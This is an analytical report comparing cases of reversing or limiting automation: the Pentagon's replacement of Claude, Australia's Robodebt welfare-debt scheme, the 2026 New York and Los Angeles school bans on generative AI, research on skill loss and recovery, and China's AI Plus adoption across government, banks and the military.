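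Even at face value, the figure does not rule out a return to human planning. If the military wanted a new plan of that size every day, and each took 50 people two weeks, it would need 14 teams working at once, or 700 people. The US armed forces have more than a million people on active duty. Finding and training 700 planners would be inconvenient, and each plan would be two weeks out of date by the time anyone carried it out, which could matter a great deal in a fast-moving war. The estimate of 700 also excludes the work of sifting sensor data to find targets, for which Sankar gave no comparison. A ban in 2026 would plausibly have been feasible, though it would have made planning considerably slower, and a ban will become harder as the people who remember the older methods leave.

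A general ban would have been harder to enforce than the removal of Claude. Staff who were told to give up Claude delayed even though they were going to receive other models. Under a general ban, they would have had only Excel and longer hours to fall back on, and so more reason to delay. At least one official was already paying for a private subscription to get work done faster at home. The department would also have had to persuade commanders to go without a tool that rival armies, including China's, are adopting.

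The harder obstacle is that the department did not want any limit. Anthropic tried to rule out two functions by contract, and the department chose to lose the model its staff liked best, and to rebuild part of its software during a war, rather than promise not to use the model for them. Other suppliers were willing to replace Anthropic, so its refusal changed which company's models the military used but left the decision about surveillance and autonomous weapons with the department. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said during the dispute that his company and most of the field shared Anthropic's two limits. If all the leading suppliers had insisted on those limits, the department would have had to choose between accepting them and using much weaker models. But by February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to lift their safeguards for the military's unclassified systems.

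## Robodebt: an automated welfare scheme in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated method to demand money back from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The scheme, known as Robodebt, was simple automation that matched two sets of records and did some division, without learning from data. It is a useful case because a Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, recorded in detail why it lasted and how it ended. The government also abandoned the method, whereas the Pentagon replaced Claude with other models and kept using AI for the same work.

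According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the government set up the inquiry in August 2022 with a budget of A$30 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) reported the following July and made 57 recommendations.

### How averaging created debts

Australian law bases welfare payments on what a person earns in each fortnight, so someone who is out of work for part of the year gets help during that time. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services. Employers reported to the tax office, but only had to state the total they had paid someone over a period, which could be the whole financial year.

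According to the Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the department asked anyone whose two income records differed to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, or simply agreed that the employer's total was right, the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period and treated the average as the person's income for each fortnight.

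For example, a person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, and then lose the job. For the next 13 fortnights, the person truthfully reports no income and receives, say, A$500 a fortnight in benefits. If the employer's record covers the whole year, the software divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns an income of A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 without work. If, for simplicity, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the department would conclude that the person should have received only A$50 a fortnight and claim back A$450 for each of the 13, or A$5,850. The department also added a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to A$6,435, even though the person owes nothing.

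Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never varies. Before Robodebt, officials had occasionally used it for such people, often with their agreement. The department had good reason to know that averaging failed for others. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated by hand. In pilots the next year, about 60% of recipients never responded to the department, so it could expect to use averaging on most people. By late January 2017, the online system had produced averaged debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through it.

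### Savings already in the budget

Before 2015, the department reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, choosing those with the largest discrepancies. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for detailed pay records. The new scheme was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken more than 43 years at the old rate. Averaging made the plan affordable because the department could claim a debt without finding out what the recipient had earned in a particular fortnight.

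In its May 2015 budget, the government included the expected proceeds in a package that it forecast would save A$1.7 billion over five years. It extended the scheme to more years in two later budget updates, and by December 2016 the savings made up a significant part of its plan for a balanced budget. InQld (2023) reports that the promised savings eventually reached A$4.7 billion.

The budget gave the welfare department a reason to automate, and the government then counted the large savings it expected from automation in that budget. A minister who wanted to stop the scheme would have had to tell Cabinet about the gap this left and ask colleagues to fill it with cuts or taxes elsewhere. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services during the public outcry of early 2017, believed that Cabinet's decision bound him to carry on. The Commission thought he could still have investigated the problems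 and raised them with senior colleagues. The Commission also wrote that during the period when the online system went live, the focus on savings meant it was "never an option to stop".

Robodebt saved A$406 million, less than a tenth of the promised total, according to InQld. Bill Shorten, a minister in the next government, quoted the Commission's estimate that the Commonwealth spent A$971 million on the scheme, more than twice what it saved. But the shortfall took years to become clear, and until then the forecast savings influenced ministers as real money would have. A treasury that counts future savings from AI in its forecasts would tie its budget to AI in the same way, whether or not the AI works.

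### What each party would have lost by stopping

The Commission's evidence shows what each party had at stake in early 2017, when the scheme's faults had become public.

| Party | What the scheme gave it | What it stood to lose by stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet and ministers | Billions in forecast savings and a tough image on welfare | The forecast, and face |
| Department of Human Services | A way to meet savings targets with few staff | The targets, or the money to pay for manual checks |
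| Senior officials | The approval of their ministers | Their reputations, if the legal advice came out |
| Debt collectors | Fees | Future fees |
| Tax office | Little that is evident | Little |

The tax office supplied the income data, and sometimes recipients' tax refunds, which the department could seize. The scheme could not have run without the tax office, but the office had already shared data with welfare agencies for years and did not need Robodebt for its own work. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a tax official told the Commission that the office had taken no specific steps to make sure each use of the data was lawful.

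The debt collectors had a direct financial interest in the scheme. Three companies earned A$11.6 million between them for pursuing nearly 300,000 debts, and recovered little more than 10 cents in the dollar, according to The New Daily's *Call for debt collectors to pay up as Robodebt fallout grows* (2023). One collector, Probe, told a Senate inquiry that its contract measured it on "recovery performance", according to a chapter published by the Parliament of Australia. These incentives probably made the collection harsher, but A$11.6 million is far too little to explain why the government kept a scheme it expected to save billions.

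The department's staffing mattered more. The department designed the scheme to keep people away from its officers, and left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters to push recipients online. According to a whistleblower, staff could not check the automated results against evidence that a person had already supplied. When the online system failed, the department had to hire many temporary workers to handle enquiries. From 2018 it also used labour-hire companies, because the government did not want more permanent public servants.

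The department still had a fallback in manual checking. Its officers had the legal power to ask employers for pay records, and some had years of experience in doing so. In 2017 the department even restored a manual step before it calculated any averaged debt. But it could not review hundreds of thousands of files by hand at a cost that would preserve the savings. Going back to manual checking would have meant smaller claims on fewer people, which was a serious loss only because the government had already counted the expected savings.

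### How the scheme ended

Several bodies that had no stake in the savings could have ended Robodebt before the courts did. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017. The Department of Social Services, which oversaw welfare policy, had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. It first withheld this advice from the Ombudsman, then handed it over with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the department's rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements", and for the next two years ministers cited this as proof that the scheme was lawful.

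The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, found in a number of cases, including one in March 2017, that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. It followed each ruling by recalculating that person's debt, but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

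In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible, and the department never had it finalised. The government changed its position only in response to two Federal Court cases in 2019. In the first, brought by a recipient named Masterton, government lawyers warned that averaging could not establish a debt for someone with irregular income. Human Services responded by recalculating the debt as nil, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. But it also sought the opinion of the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaged data could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady earnings.

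On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged data alone. Affected recipients began a class action the same day. The government then settled the second case, brought by a recipient named Amato, and accepted a Federal Court declaration that averaged data alone could not establish a debt. By May 2020 the Solicitor-General had advised that the government was bound to lose the recipients' claim for the return of their money, and the government announced refunds.

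The court's independence mattered because its budget, staff and reputation did not depend on the scheme. The Ombudsman and the tribunal were independent in the same way, so independence alone was not enough. The court could also rule on the method itself, and the government could not limit that ruling to one person's case. The prospect of such a ruling made officials seek advice that they could not ignore. But the court needed people willing to sue, and the first attempt shows how easily a department can avoid a ruling by giving a single claimant what they want.

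Shorten quotes the Commission's finding that Renée Leon, who became head of Human Services in 2017, took the first steps to end the scheme, before the minister who claimed the credit. She had played no part in creating it. The Australian Government, by then led by the other main party, said in its 2023 response that its predecessors had defended Robodebt "until the last minute". The dates largely support this judgment, though it is partisan.

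### What the government paid

The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. News reports usually value the settlement at A$1.2 billion. RNZ (2025) breaks this down into more than A$720 million in refunds, A$400 million in demands that the government dropped and A$112 million in compensation. Only the compensation went beyond returning or cancelling money that the government should never have demanded.

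The claimants appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. The lawyers running the settlement expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. They expect payments to people who chose an individual assessment to start in mid-2028.

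| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refunds to about 381,000 people | A$746 million |
| Compensation under the first settlement, paid in 2022 | about A$112 million |
| Further compensation under the new settlement | A$475 million |
| Legal and administrative costs of the new settlement | up to A$73.5 million |
| Total | about A$1.4 billion |

Reuters (2025) reports a total of A$2.4 billion. The difference is mostly debts that the government cancelled before anyone had paid them. The government wrote off A$1.751 billion in all. Adding the two settlements gives almost exactly A$2.4 billion, so the A$746 million in refunds is probably part of the A$1.751 billion.

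Ending averaging cost very little by comparison. The official totals include no separate figure for it, but the government did it with a ministerial announcement. The department had already suspended averaging from February to August 2017 for people who had received a first letter but not completed a review. It could have extended that suspension to everyone and made it permanent without buying a new system.

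However, the A$1.4 billion does not belong in the *removal cost*. The government owed the refunds because it had taken the money unlawfully, and stopping the scheme only revealed that obligation. Delay increased the amount taxpayers had to cover. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's report, estimates that about 433,000 people received illegitimate debts. By late January 2017, the online system had produced averaged debts for about 99,000 people. That count leaves out earlier manual reviews, but stopping then would plausibly have spared most of the people who received debts later. Each month's delay also let the officials and ministers responsible put off an accounting of the total.

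### Concealment and fear

The Commission found a good deal of evidence that dishonesty, more than any mutual dependence between institutions, kept Robodebt going. In early 2015 the Department of Social Services advised that averaging would need a change in the law. Officials at Human Services removed the references to averaging from the proposal, and the version sent to Cabinet's budget committee said the way the department assessed income would not change. In 2017 the head of Human Services halted a request for legal advice and decided that the consultancy PwC should not deliver a critical report it had nearly finished.

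Fear made it harder for officials to be honest as time passed. Leon said that in 2018 she asked her chief counsel more than once whether the scheme was lawful, and that the counsel assured her it was. The Commission thought that a frank answer would have raised the question of why the counsel had not given it in 2017. Officials lower down had similar reasons to keep quiet, and one described a fear of delivering bad news. Each time people vouch for a system, they have more to lose by admitting its faults, and this can happen without two complementary institutions.

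Later investigations confirmed part of this account. On 11 March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission announced that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). It found that Mark Withnell, of Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet, and that Serena Wilson, of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It referred neither for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

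It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had sponsored the proposal as social services minister. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that it blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to notice the misleading advice. These findings are narrower than the "dishonesty and collusion" the Royal Commission described, partly because the investigators looked only at particular events and applied a legal test of corruption. They still include deliberate deception at two of the points where the scheme could have been stopped, when Cabinet approved it and when the Ombudsman investigated it.

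Concealment cannot fully explain why Robodebt lasted, because the inaccurate debts were public knowledge. The press reported on them widely in December 2016 and January 2017, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister to explain how averaging produced them. The government still defended the scheme for almost three more years. The main thing that stayed hidden during that time was the legal advice.

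The savings booked in the budget help explain the concealment. The Commission concluded that the head of Human Services knew in 2015 that the Cabinet proposal was misleading, but kept silent because the minister wanted the scheme and could not get the savings without averaging. She called her failure to correct the document an oversight. On the Commission's reading, her silence also kept the savings in the budget.

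Among the five questions for the cases, the one about what others had to change gives the strongest evidence against *institutional complementarity*. When averaging stopped, no bank had to rewrite its lending rules, and no other agency is known to have had to redesign its work. The tax office and the welfare agency were still exchanging data in 2023, when the Commission recommended a legal review of the practice. Cabinet had authority over the welfare departments and the budget, so nobody needed to negotiate a *coordinated change*. Ministers could have stopped Robodebt at any time, and most of what they would have given up was savings that had been wrongly forecast.

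## School bans on generative AI and the supply of unaided skills

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States stopped many of their students from using generative AI. Unlike the Pentagon, which replaced Claude with other models, these districts mostly chose to teach without AI. A district controls its classrooms, but not the employers who hire its graduates, the universities that admit them, the companies that sell it software or the homes where students do homework. If AI use in those places makes AI in schools more valuable, a district that stops using AI on its own should come under pressure to bring it back.

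### The ban of 2023

School districts had blocked generative AI once before. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release, and New York City blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same. These blocks were brief, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT, and in August the Los Angeles superintendent said his district was looking into a more permissive policy.

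Banks gave his reasons in an essay for the education news site Chalkbeat, including that students would work in a world where they needed to understand generative AI. This is the best evidence that demand from outside the schools has changed a ban, but it reflects what Banks expected of employers. Few employers can have reorganised their work around a chatbot less than six months old. The ban was also easy to reverse, since the district only had to unblock a website.

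By 2026, the strongest pressure in New York came from parents and teachers who wanted less AI. In March, the district proposed guidelines that would have left most decisions about student use to individual teachers. After an intense backlash, the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, said the draft "missed the mark" and shelved it.

### What the 2026 bans cover

Both districts announced their new rules on 2 September. According to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026), the Los Angeles decision surprised even school board members.

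| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Students covered | Nearly 600,000, from age two to eighth grade (about age 14) | About 378,000, in all grades |
| Duration | The 2026–27 school year | The 2026–27 school year |
| High school | Two 45-minute lessons about AI, and supervised pilots for up to 50,000 students | No access |
| Main means of enforcement | Switching off AI features in school software, or dropping the software | A web filter on the district's laptops and tablets |
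| Next step | Advisory report in April 2027 | Committee recommendations by the end of the school year |

Los Angeles previously let students aged 13 and over use approved AI tools after a lesson on responsible use, according to K-12 Dive. New York makes exceptions for students with disabilities, English learners, and career courses such as computer science. Its pilots are small, and in one, students use a writing tool called Quill for no more than 15 minutes a week.

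New York City Public Schools has removed AI for its younger students but kept it for staff. Teachers may plan lessons with it, but the district's *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* forbids them to use it for grading or for decisions about student promotion.

The AI built into school software was harder to find. Education Week (2026) reports that New York would turn off the AI components of roughly 38 products, including the reading tool Amira Learning, and drop any product whose AI it could not disconnect. Victor Lee, an education researcher at Stanford, told Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, that turning off generative AI for a whole school was very difficult and perhaps impossible. Programs for making slides and graphics use it to suggest layouts, and some translation and read-aloud tools depend on it. Lee thought that a district announcing a ban probably means to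 ban chatbots and tools that write an essay or solve a problem for the student.

Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in New York, called it a "lazy argument" to say that schools should not try because AI is everywhere. She has a point, since a ban on essay-writing tools can protect writing practice even if the slide software still suggests a layout. But a partial ban is an easier test of whether one domain can give up AI on its own, because schools keep the uses they would find hardest to replace.

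### Google's condition

Google supplies more of the technology in American schools than any other company, and its search engine now summarises results with generative AI. Los Angeles at first told students not to interact with the summaries, but students could still read them.

In August 2026 Google opened its Gemini chatbot to students of all ages through Google Classroom, in districts that had already allowed some access (Education Week, 2026). Educators and parents protested. ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026) reports that on 3 November Google announced it would switch off its AI tools and search engine for school accounts until administrators turned them on, and that schools that opted out of the AI tools would lose search too. LA School Report's *New AI 'Ultimatum' Sparks Concern Over Google's Power in California Schools* (2026) gives January as the start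 date.

This makes a ban harder, but the added difficulty comes from Google's decision to bundle AI summaries with search. Schools used search without AI summaries for decades, and Google could remove the difficulty by offering it that way again. Hegseth's order to military contractors similarly added losses that removing Claude would not have caused by itself. Farrell and Klemperer's account of suppliers' power over existing customers explains Google's position better than institutional complementarity does.

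Schools also have other search engines as a *fallback*, with an ordinary *switching cost*. Ross (2026) points out in *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* that a district would need to check each one for AI features, privacy and compatibility with its own systems.

So far the pressure seems to have hardened the districts' position. Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*, reports that large school systems were taking a stronger stance by the start of December, and that Los Angeles had reportedly used another company's app to block the AI summaries. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the Los Angeles board's AI committee, accused Google of trying to "hold school districts hostage". New York's moratorium was still in force in late November. But the districts have not yet had to teach without Google's search engine, so January will be a better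 test.

The protests did lead Google to stop switching Gemini on by default. Clancy had argued that restrictions push companies to change their products. Google's condition on search suggests that a company may also respond by making the restriction more burdensome.

### Other pressures from outside

Employers have influenced the exceptions to New York's ban more than the ban itself. The district allows AI in career courses so that students gain the skills they need to compete for jobs. In a statement in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC, welcomed this and asked the city to later go beyond one hour a week in high schools, where it already allowed some AI use.

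Universities could put pressure on schools by expecting new students to know how to use AI, or by forbidding it in admissions essays and exams. New York's policy page cites workplaces but not university rules, and no district is known to have changed a ban because of such rules.

Federal policy encourages AI in schools without requiring it. An executive order of April 2025 set up a White House task force to promote the "appropriate integration" of AI, according to Good Morning America. In August 2026 the Education Department warned schools not to confuse educational technology with consumer technology, but said limits on devices were a local decision. State politics varies. New York's governor praised the city's moratorium, while a Maryland state senator called her state's school policies "all over the map", according to Kiowa County Press' *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts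 scramble*.

Students' use of AI at home weakens the bans. The Los Angeles filter covers a personal device only while the student is signed in to a district account, and students can sign out. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for children, gave Google's AI search features 180 homework assignments, and they completed every one. Districts that want students to practise without AI may have to move more of the work into the classroom, where they can block it.

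Other districts may follow. About half the candidates for Chicago's school board signed a pledge to support a three-year moratorium, according to News From The States, and smaller districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington have blocked or limited AI tools. Most American districts still allow more AI use than New York or Los Angeles does.

After three months, outside pressure is not known to have reversed either of the 2026 bans. That is a short time, and New York's ban lasts only one year, so its opponents need only prevent a renewal. Mills Rodrigo expects any attempt to lift the restrictions to meet organised opposition, which did not exist on the same scale in 2023.

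It is also too early to test the theory's main prediction. In the four-domain example, everyone feels the loss of a partner at once. But a student who entered eighth grade in September 2026 will normally finish high school in 2031, so employers cannot yet have lost or gained anything from how New York taught that student.

### How other domains could lose their fallback

The same delay applies if schools keep AI. Employers would not notice for years that new recruits could no longer work without it, and the problem would then be slow to correct. Organisations can fall back on unaided work only if they have people who can do it, and most of those people learned at school and then on simple tasks in their first jobs. If students and junior staff hand that work to AI, each organisation will have fewer such people, even though it never decided to give them up.

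Retirement alone would greatly reduce the number of people with unaided skills. Suppose a ministry has 1,000 officials who can check income records by hand, and 4% of them retire each year. If nobody new learns, 665 will remain after ten years and 442 after twenty, even if none of them forgets how.

This is the kind of link between domains that the theory requires, like the earlier example of ministries that draft with AI and schools that stop teaching unaided drafting. The bans in New York and Los Angeles could weaken that link by maintaining the supply of unaided skills. Whether they do depends on how much skill people lose and how hard it is to recover.

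### What studies have measured

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) gathers studies in which people did worse without a tool after a period of using it. The best known concerns endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics had introduced an AI system that flags suspicious tissue. They compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI before the system was introduced and about three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative decline of 21%.

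The design cannot establish that AI caused the decline, because the patients before and after were different people and there was no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The study also did not follow the doctors long enough to show whether their detection rates would have recovered after a few weeks without AI. Still, it measured experienced professionals doing their jobs, which makes it more relevant to falling back on unaided work than most laboratory tasks.

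Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment in which some high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and others practised without it. After four 90-minute sessions, students with unrestricted access scored 17% lower on unassisted exams than students who had practised without it. Another group used a version that gave hints but not direct answers, and showed no such gap. Because the experiment compared groups, the 17% probably reflects mathematics the students never learned more than mathematics they forgot. Failing to learn may also matter more than forgetting for the supply of skills.

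The evidence on pilots is older and comes from ordinary automation. In a simulator study, six of 16 airline pilots (38%) failed basic tests of whether they understood the aircraft's situation. The pilots' hand-flying skills held up well. Skills seem to decay at different rates, and the ones at risk in this study were keeping track of the situation and planning. An official needs the same skills to notice an AI system's mistakes.

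Wider research on learning with AI is mixed. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that some studies have found that personalised AI tutors can improve learning, while others have linked AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. The difference Bastani and colleagues found between hints and direct answers may explain part of the disagreement. Mayor Zohran Mamdani defended New York's moratorium by saying he had yet to see a study showing benefits for young students, apart from company-sponsored research, according to the NYC Mayor's Office (2026). The mixed evidence is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the ban will help students learn.

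AI researchers have paid little attention to the loss of skills. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to cognition or mental health, but none on skill loss.

### A model of slow recovery

Park and colleagues go further than these studies and predict that lost skills could be almost impossible to recover. Their model has two quantities, each between 0 and 1. H is how capable people are without AI, and D is the share of tasks they delegate to it. Capability changes over time according to

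dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning. People learn at a rate α, only on the tasks they still do themselves, and faster if they already have some skill. The small number ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, lets people with no skill begin to learn. The second term is forgetting, which has a rate β and increases with delegation. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own and when others around them delegate.

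Together the equations produce two stable outcomes, as in the game between the ministry and the banks. In one, people keep their skills and delegate nothing. In the other, they delegate everything and their skills disappear. Park and colleagues then simulated many individuals with some random variation and found a sharp change when K was about 0.85:

| AI capability relative to human experts (K) | Human capability that remains (H) |
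|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

The estimate of K is AI scores on professional examinations and a coding test divided by expert human scores. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. If the model is right, the decline has begun, although these scores are weak evidence of whether an AI system can do a whole job.

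The prediction of slow recovery depends heavily on how one reads the first equation. Park and colleagues write that recovery from near zero takes roughly 1/(αε), or 100/α, which would be correct if people kept learning at their initial speed. But in the equation learning accelerates as skill grows, and if people stop delegating altogether, H climbs from 0 to one half in about 4.6/α, less than a twentieth of the time. If training takes a complete beginner to half capability in five years, then under the equation a workforce that had lost all its skill would also return to half capability in five years, whereas 1/(αε) gives 109 years.

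In this model, a lasting ban on delegation always restores the skill eventually. But under the second equation, if officials lift the ban while people are still less capable than the AI, people start delegating again and lose what they had regained. A one-year moratorium could therefore do little for adults who had already lost a skill, even if a ten-year one would work.

The model also leaves out teachers. Park and colleagues estimated α at 0.013 from school data. If that is a yearly rate, a population that starts from nothing would need about 350 years to reach half capability, yet schools teach children who know no mathematics to a useful level in about ten years. Children learn quickly because adults who already have the skill teach them. Recovery would become slow if nobody who could teach a skill were left, though for many skills books and other countries could still help.

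The data behind the model do not test recovery. Park and colleagues calibrated the forgetting rate for education, medicine, navigation and aviation using one observed decline in each, and they acknowledge that one number cannot test a model adjusted to match it. They also fitted the model closely to 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, but they used internet adoption in place of delegation to AI, and scores may have fallen for many other reasons, including the pandemic. No country in the data gave up the internet, so nobody could observe what happens afterwards.

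### Practice, and skills that people no longer need

The most practical reply to these worries is that people can keep skills by using them. In Park and colleagues' simulations, a rule that people do 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more capability than the baseline. The baseline can be very low, so capability may remain low even with the rule. If the baseline were 0.16, the rule would raise capability to about 0.31.

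The result also depends on how fast people learn compared with how fast they forget. By the first equation alone, if people delegate 80% of their tasks and learn ten times as fast as they forget, capability settles at about 0.6. At the rates from the school data, where people learn only about three times as fast as they forget, it settles below 0.04. The same quota of practice could be ample for one skill and useless for another, and the pilots' results are consistent with this.

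A firm that pays juniors to practice by doing slow, unaided work may lose them to a rival once they are good at it. German employers faced less of this risk while industry-wide wages made poaching difficult, but most firms that use AI have no such protection. Schools, by contrast, can require practice from everyone and do not have to earn a return on it. This is an argument for bans like New York's even if AI is not bad for learning in general, but it depends on students also doing the work themselves at home.

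Another reply is that many skills can be lost without harm. Few offices need anyone who can do long division quickly, and Park and colleagues place calculators in the safe region of their model. A clinic whose AI always works may lose little if its doctors get worse at finding adenomas without it, so long as the doctors and the AI together find more than the doctors used to find alone. The skills worth practising are those people would need during an outage or after deciding to stop using AI, and those that let them judge whether its output is right. An organisation could list the first kind by asking which tasks it could not suspend for a month. The second kind is harder to list, because people may need to be able to do a task to notice that the AI has done it badly.

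The studies covered four sessions and three months, which is long enough to show a decline but not whether it continues, levels off or reverses. A hospital could find out at modest cost by having some endoscopists work without AI for several months and tracking their detection rates. But if AI helps doctors find adenomas, the patients they saw in those months would face a higher risk of a missed one. Any rule that makes professionals practise without AI creates a similar risk for the people they serve wherever AI improves their work.

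## China's adoption of AI in government, banks, schools and the military

China's central government directs the schools, the civil service and the largest banks, and the ruling Communist Party commands the army. By contrast, the officials who run New York's schools have no authority over the employers, universities and software companies around them. AI has spread through all four Chinese domains at about the same time since early 2025, so China comes closer than any other case here to the four-domain worked example. Links between institutions usually form without anyone designing them, but some Chinese plans are meant to create them.

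### The AI Plus plan

The main policy is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), or AI Plus. The State Council, China's cabinet, adopted it on 21 August 2025 and published it five days later. It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. Finance is one of several services included under industry, while education is under livelihoods and public administration is under governance. The plan does not mention the military, but it calls for AI to help in "maintaining and shaping national security".

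The plan's main targets are for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan does not define this rate, and the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, notes that there is no guidance on how to measure it. The smart devices listed in the plan include phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables, so the rate could rise considerably as people replace their phones, even if no bank or ministry changes how it works.

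The plan also has no formula for scoring officials against the targets. It makes the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, responsible for coordination and tells regions to adapt the plan to local conditions. Officials have a less formal incentive. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, describes such plans as a "call-and-response", in which the leadership announces a priority and officials can expect better performance marks and faster promotion for almost anything they do to advance it.

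Local governments responded quickly. In its AI Plus action plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), the Chongqing municipal government promised in December 2025 to pass 70% in 2026, a year before the national deadline, and 80% in 2027. By July 2026, 18 provinces had included the initiative in their new five-year plans, according to the Digital China Summit (2026). These promises show that officials want the leadership to see them adopting AI, but are poor evidence of how much AI anyone uses.

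### How DeepSeek spread

Adoption was well under way before AI Plus. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight language model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Until then, according to Trivium China's *Chinese state institutions rapidly adopt DeepSeek* (2025), the best models were either foreign-controlled or closed, which made them risky or expensive for state bodies.

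Guangzhou had put DeepSeek on its government network by mid-February (Jiang, Li and Yuan, *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech*, 2025). On 4 March Beijing's city government introduced an "AI civil servant" that answers questions from people registering businesses. The technology think tank Zhiding counted 72 provincial and city governments that had fully deployed DeepSeek by early March (Thome, *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*, 2025). Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the country's largest commercial lender, announced on 8 March that it had installed the model on its own systems (Global Times, *Multiple banks deploy DeepSeek AI models for customer service, credit approval*, 2025). Shenzhen University and Zhejiang University launched courses on DeepSeek in February.

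The military has also sought tools based on DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of military procurement documents from the six months to October 2025 with requests for them. Reuters (2025) saw a dozen such tenders but only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival model.

The release of a cheap, capable, Chinese-made model explains this rapid spread at least as well as the theory's prediction that adoption in one domain makes adoption in the others more attractive. The model became available to everyone in the same month and removed the same two obstacles for all of them. Cities, banks and army units would have had reason to try it even if they had no dealings with each other.

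### Announcements and use

Much of the early adoption was shallow. *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, summarises reporting by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone on "all-in-one machines", the ready-made computers on which many state bodies run DeepSeek. Only one leading vendor had made any repeat sales, of two machines to a research institute. Starting in April 2025, enquiries at one seller fell from hundreds a day to little more than ten. The first buyers, mostly state-owned companies and local governments, had largely wanted to be able to say they had adopted DeepSeek.

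The central government recognised the problem. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which the Cyberspace Administration of China and the state planning agency wrote for government departments, warn against "digital formalism", including "forced or ineffective usage". They also call for performance evaluations of AI applications, so departments may eventually have to show results. By December 2025, AI agents in government were moving from trials to wider use, according to *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), a joint report by Peking University and CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry. The report is more recent than Leiphone's evidence, but CAICT has a role in promoting the technology.

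Banks publish more informative figures on their use of AI. China Daily (2025) reports that Postal Savings Bank's AI assistants support more than 30,000 loan approvals a day. The assistants sort and read images of documents, a much more limited task than deciding who gets a loan. China Merchants Bank said that its 856 uses of large models replaced more than 15.56 million hours of manual work in 2025, equal to the work of over 8,000 full-time employees, according to China Daily's *Financial majors step up AI-driven strategic overhaul* (2026). These are the banks' own estimates, and a bank that wants to look modern to investors has reason to exaggerate.

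| Domain | Best available count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Local government | 72 provincial and city governments by early March 2025 | Reported deployment |
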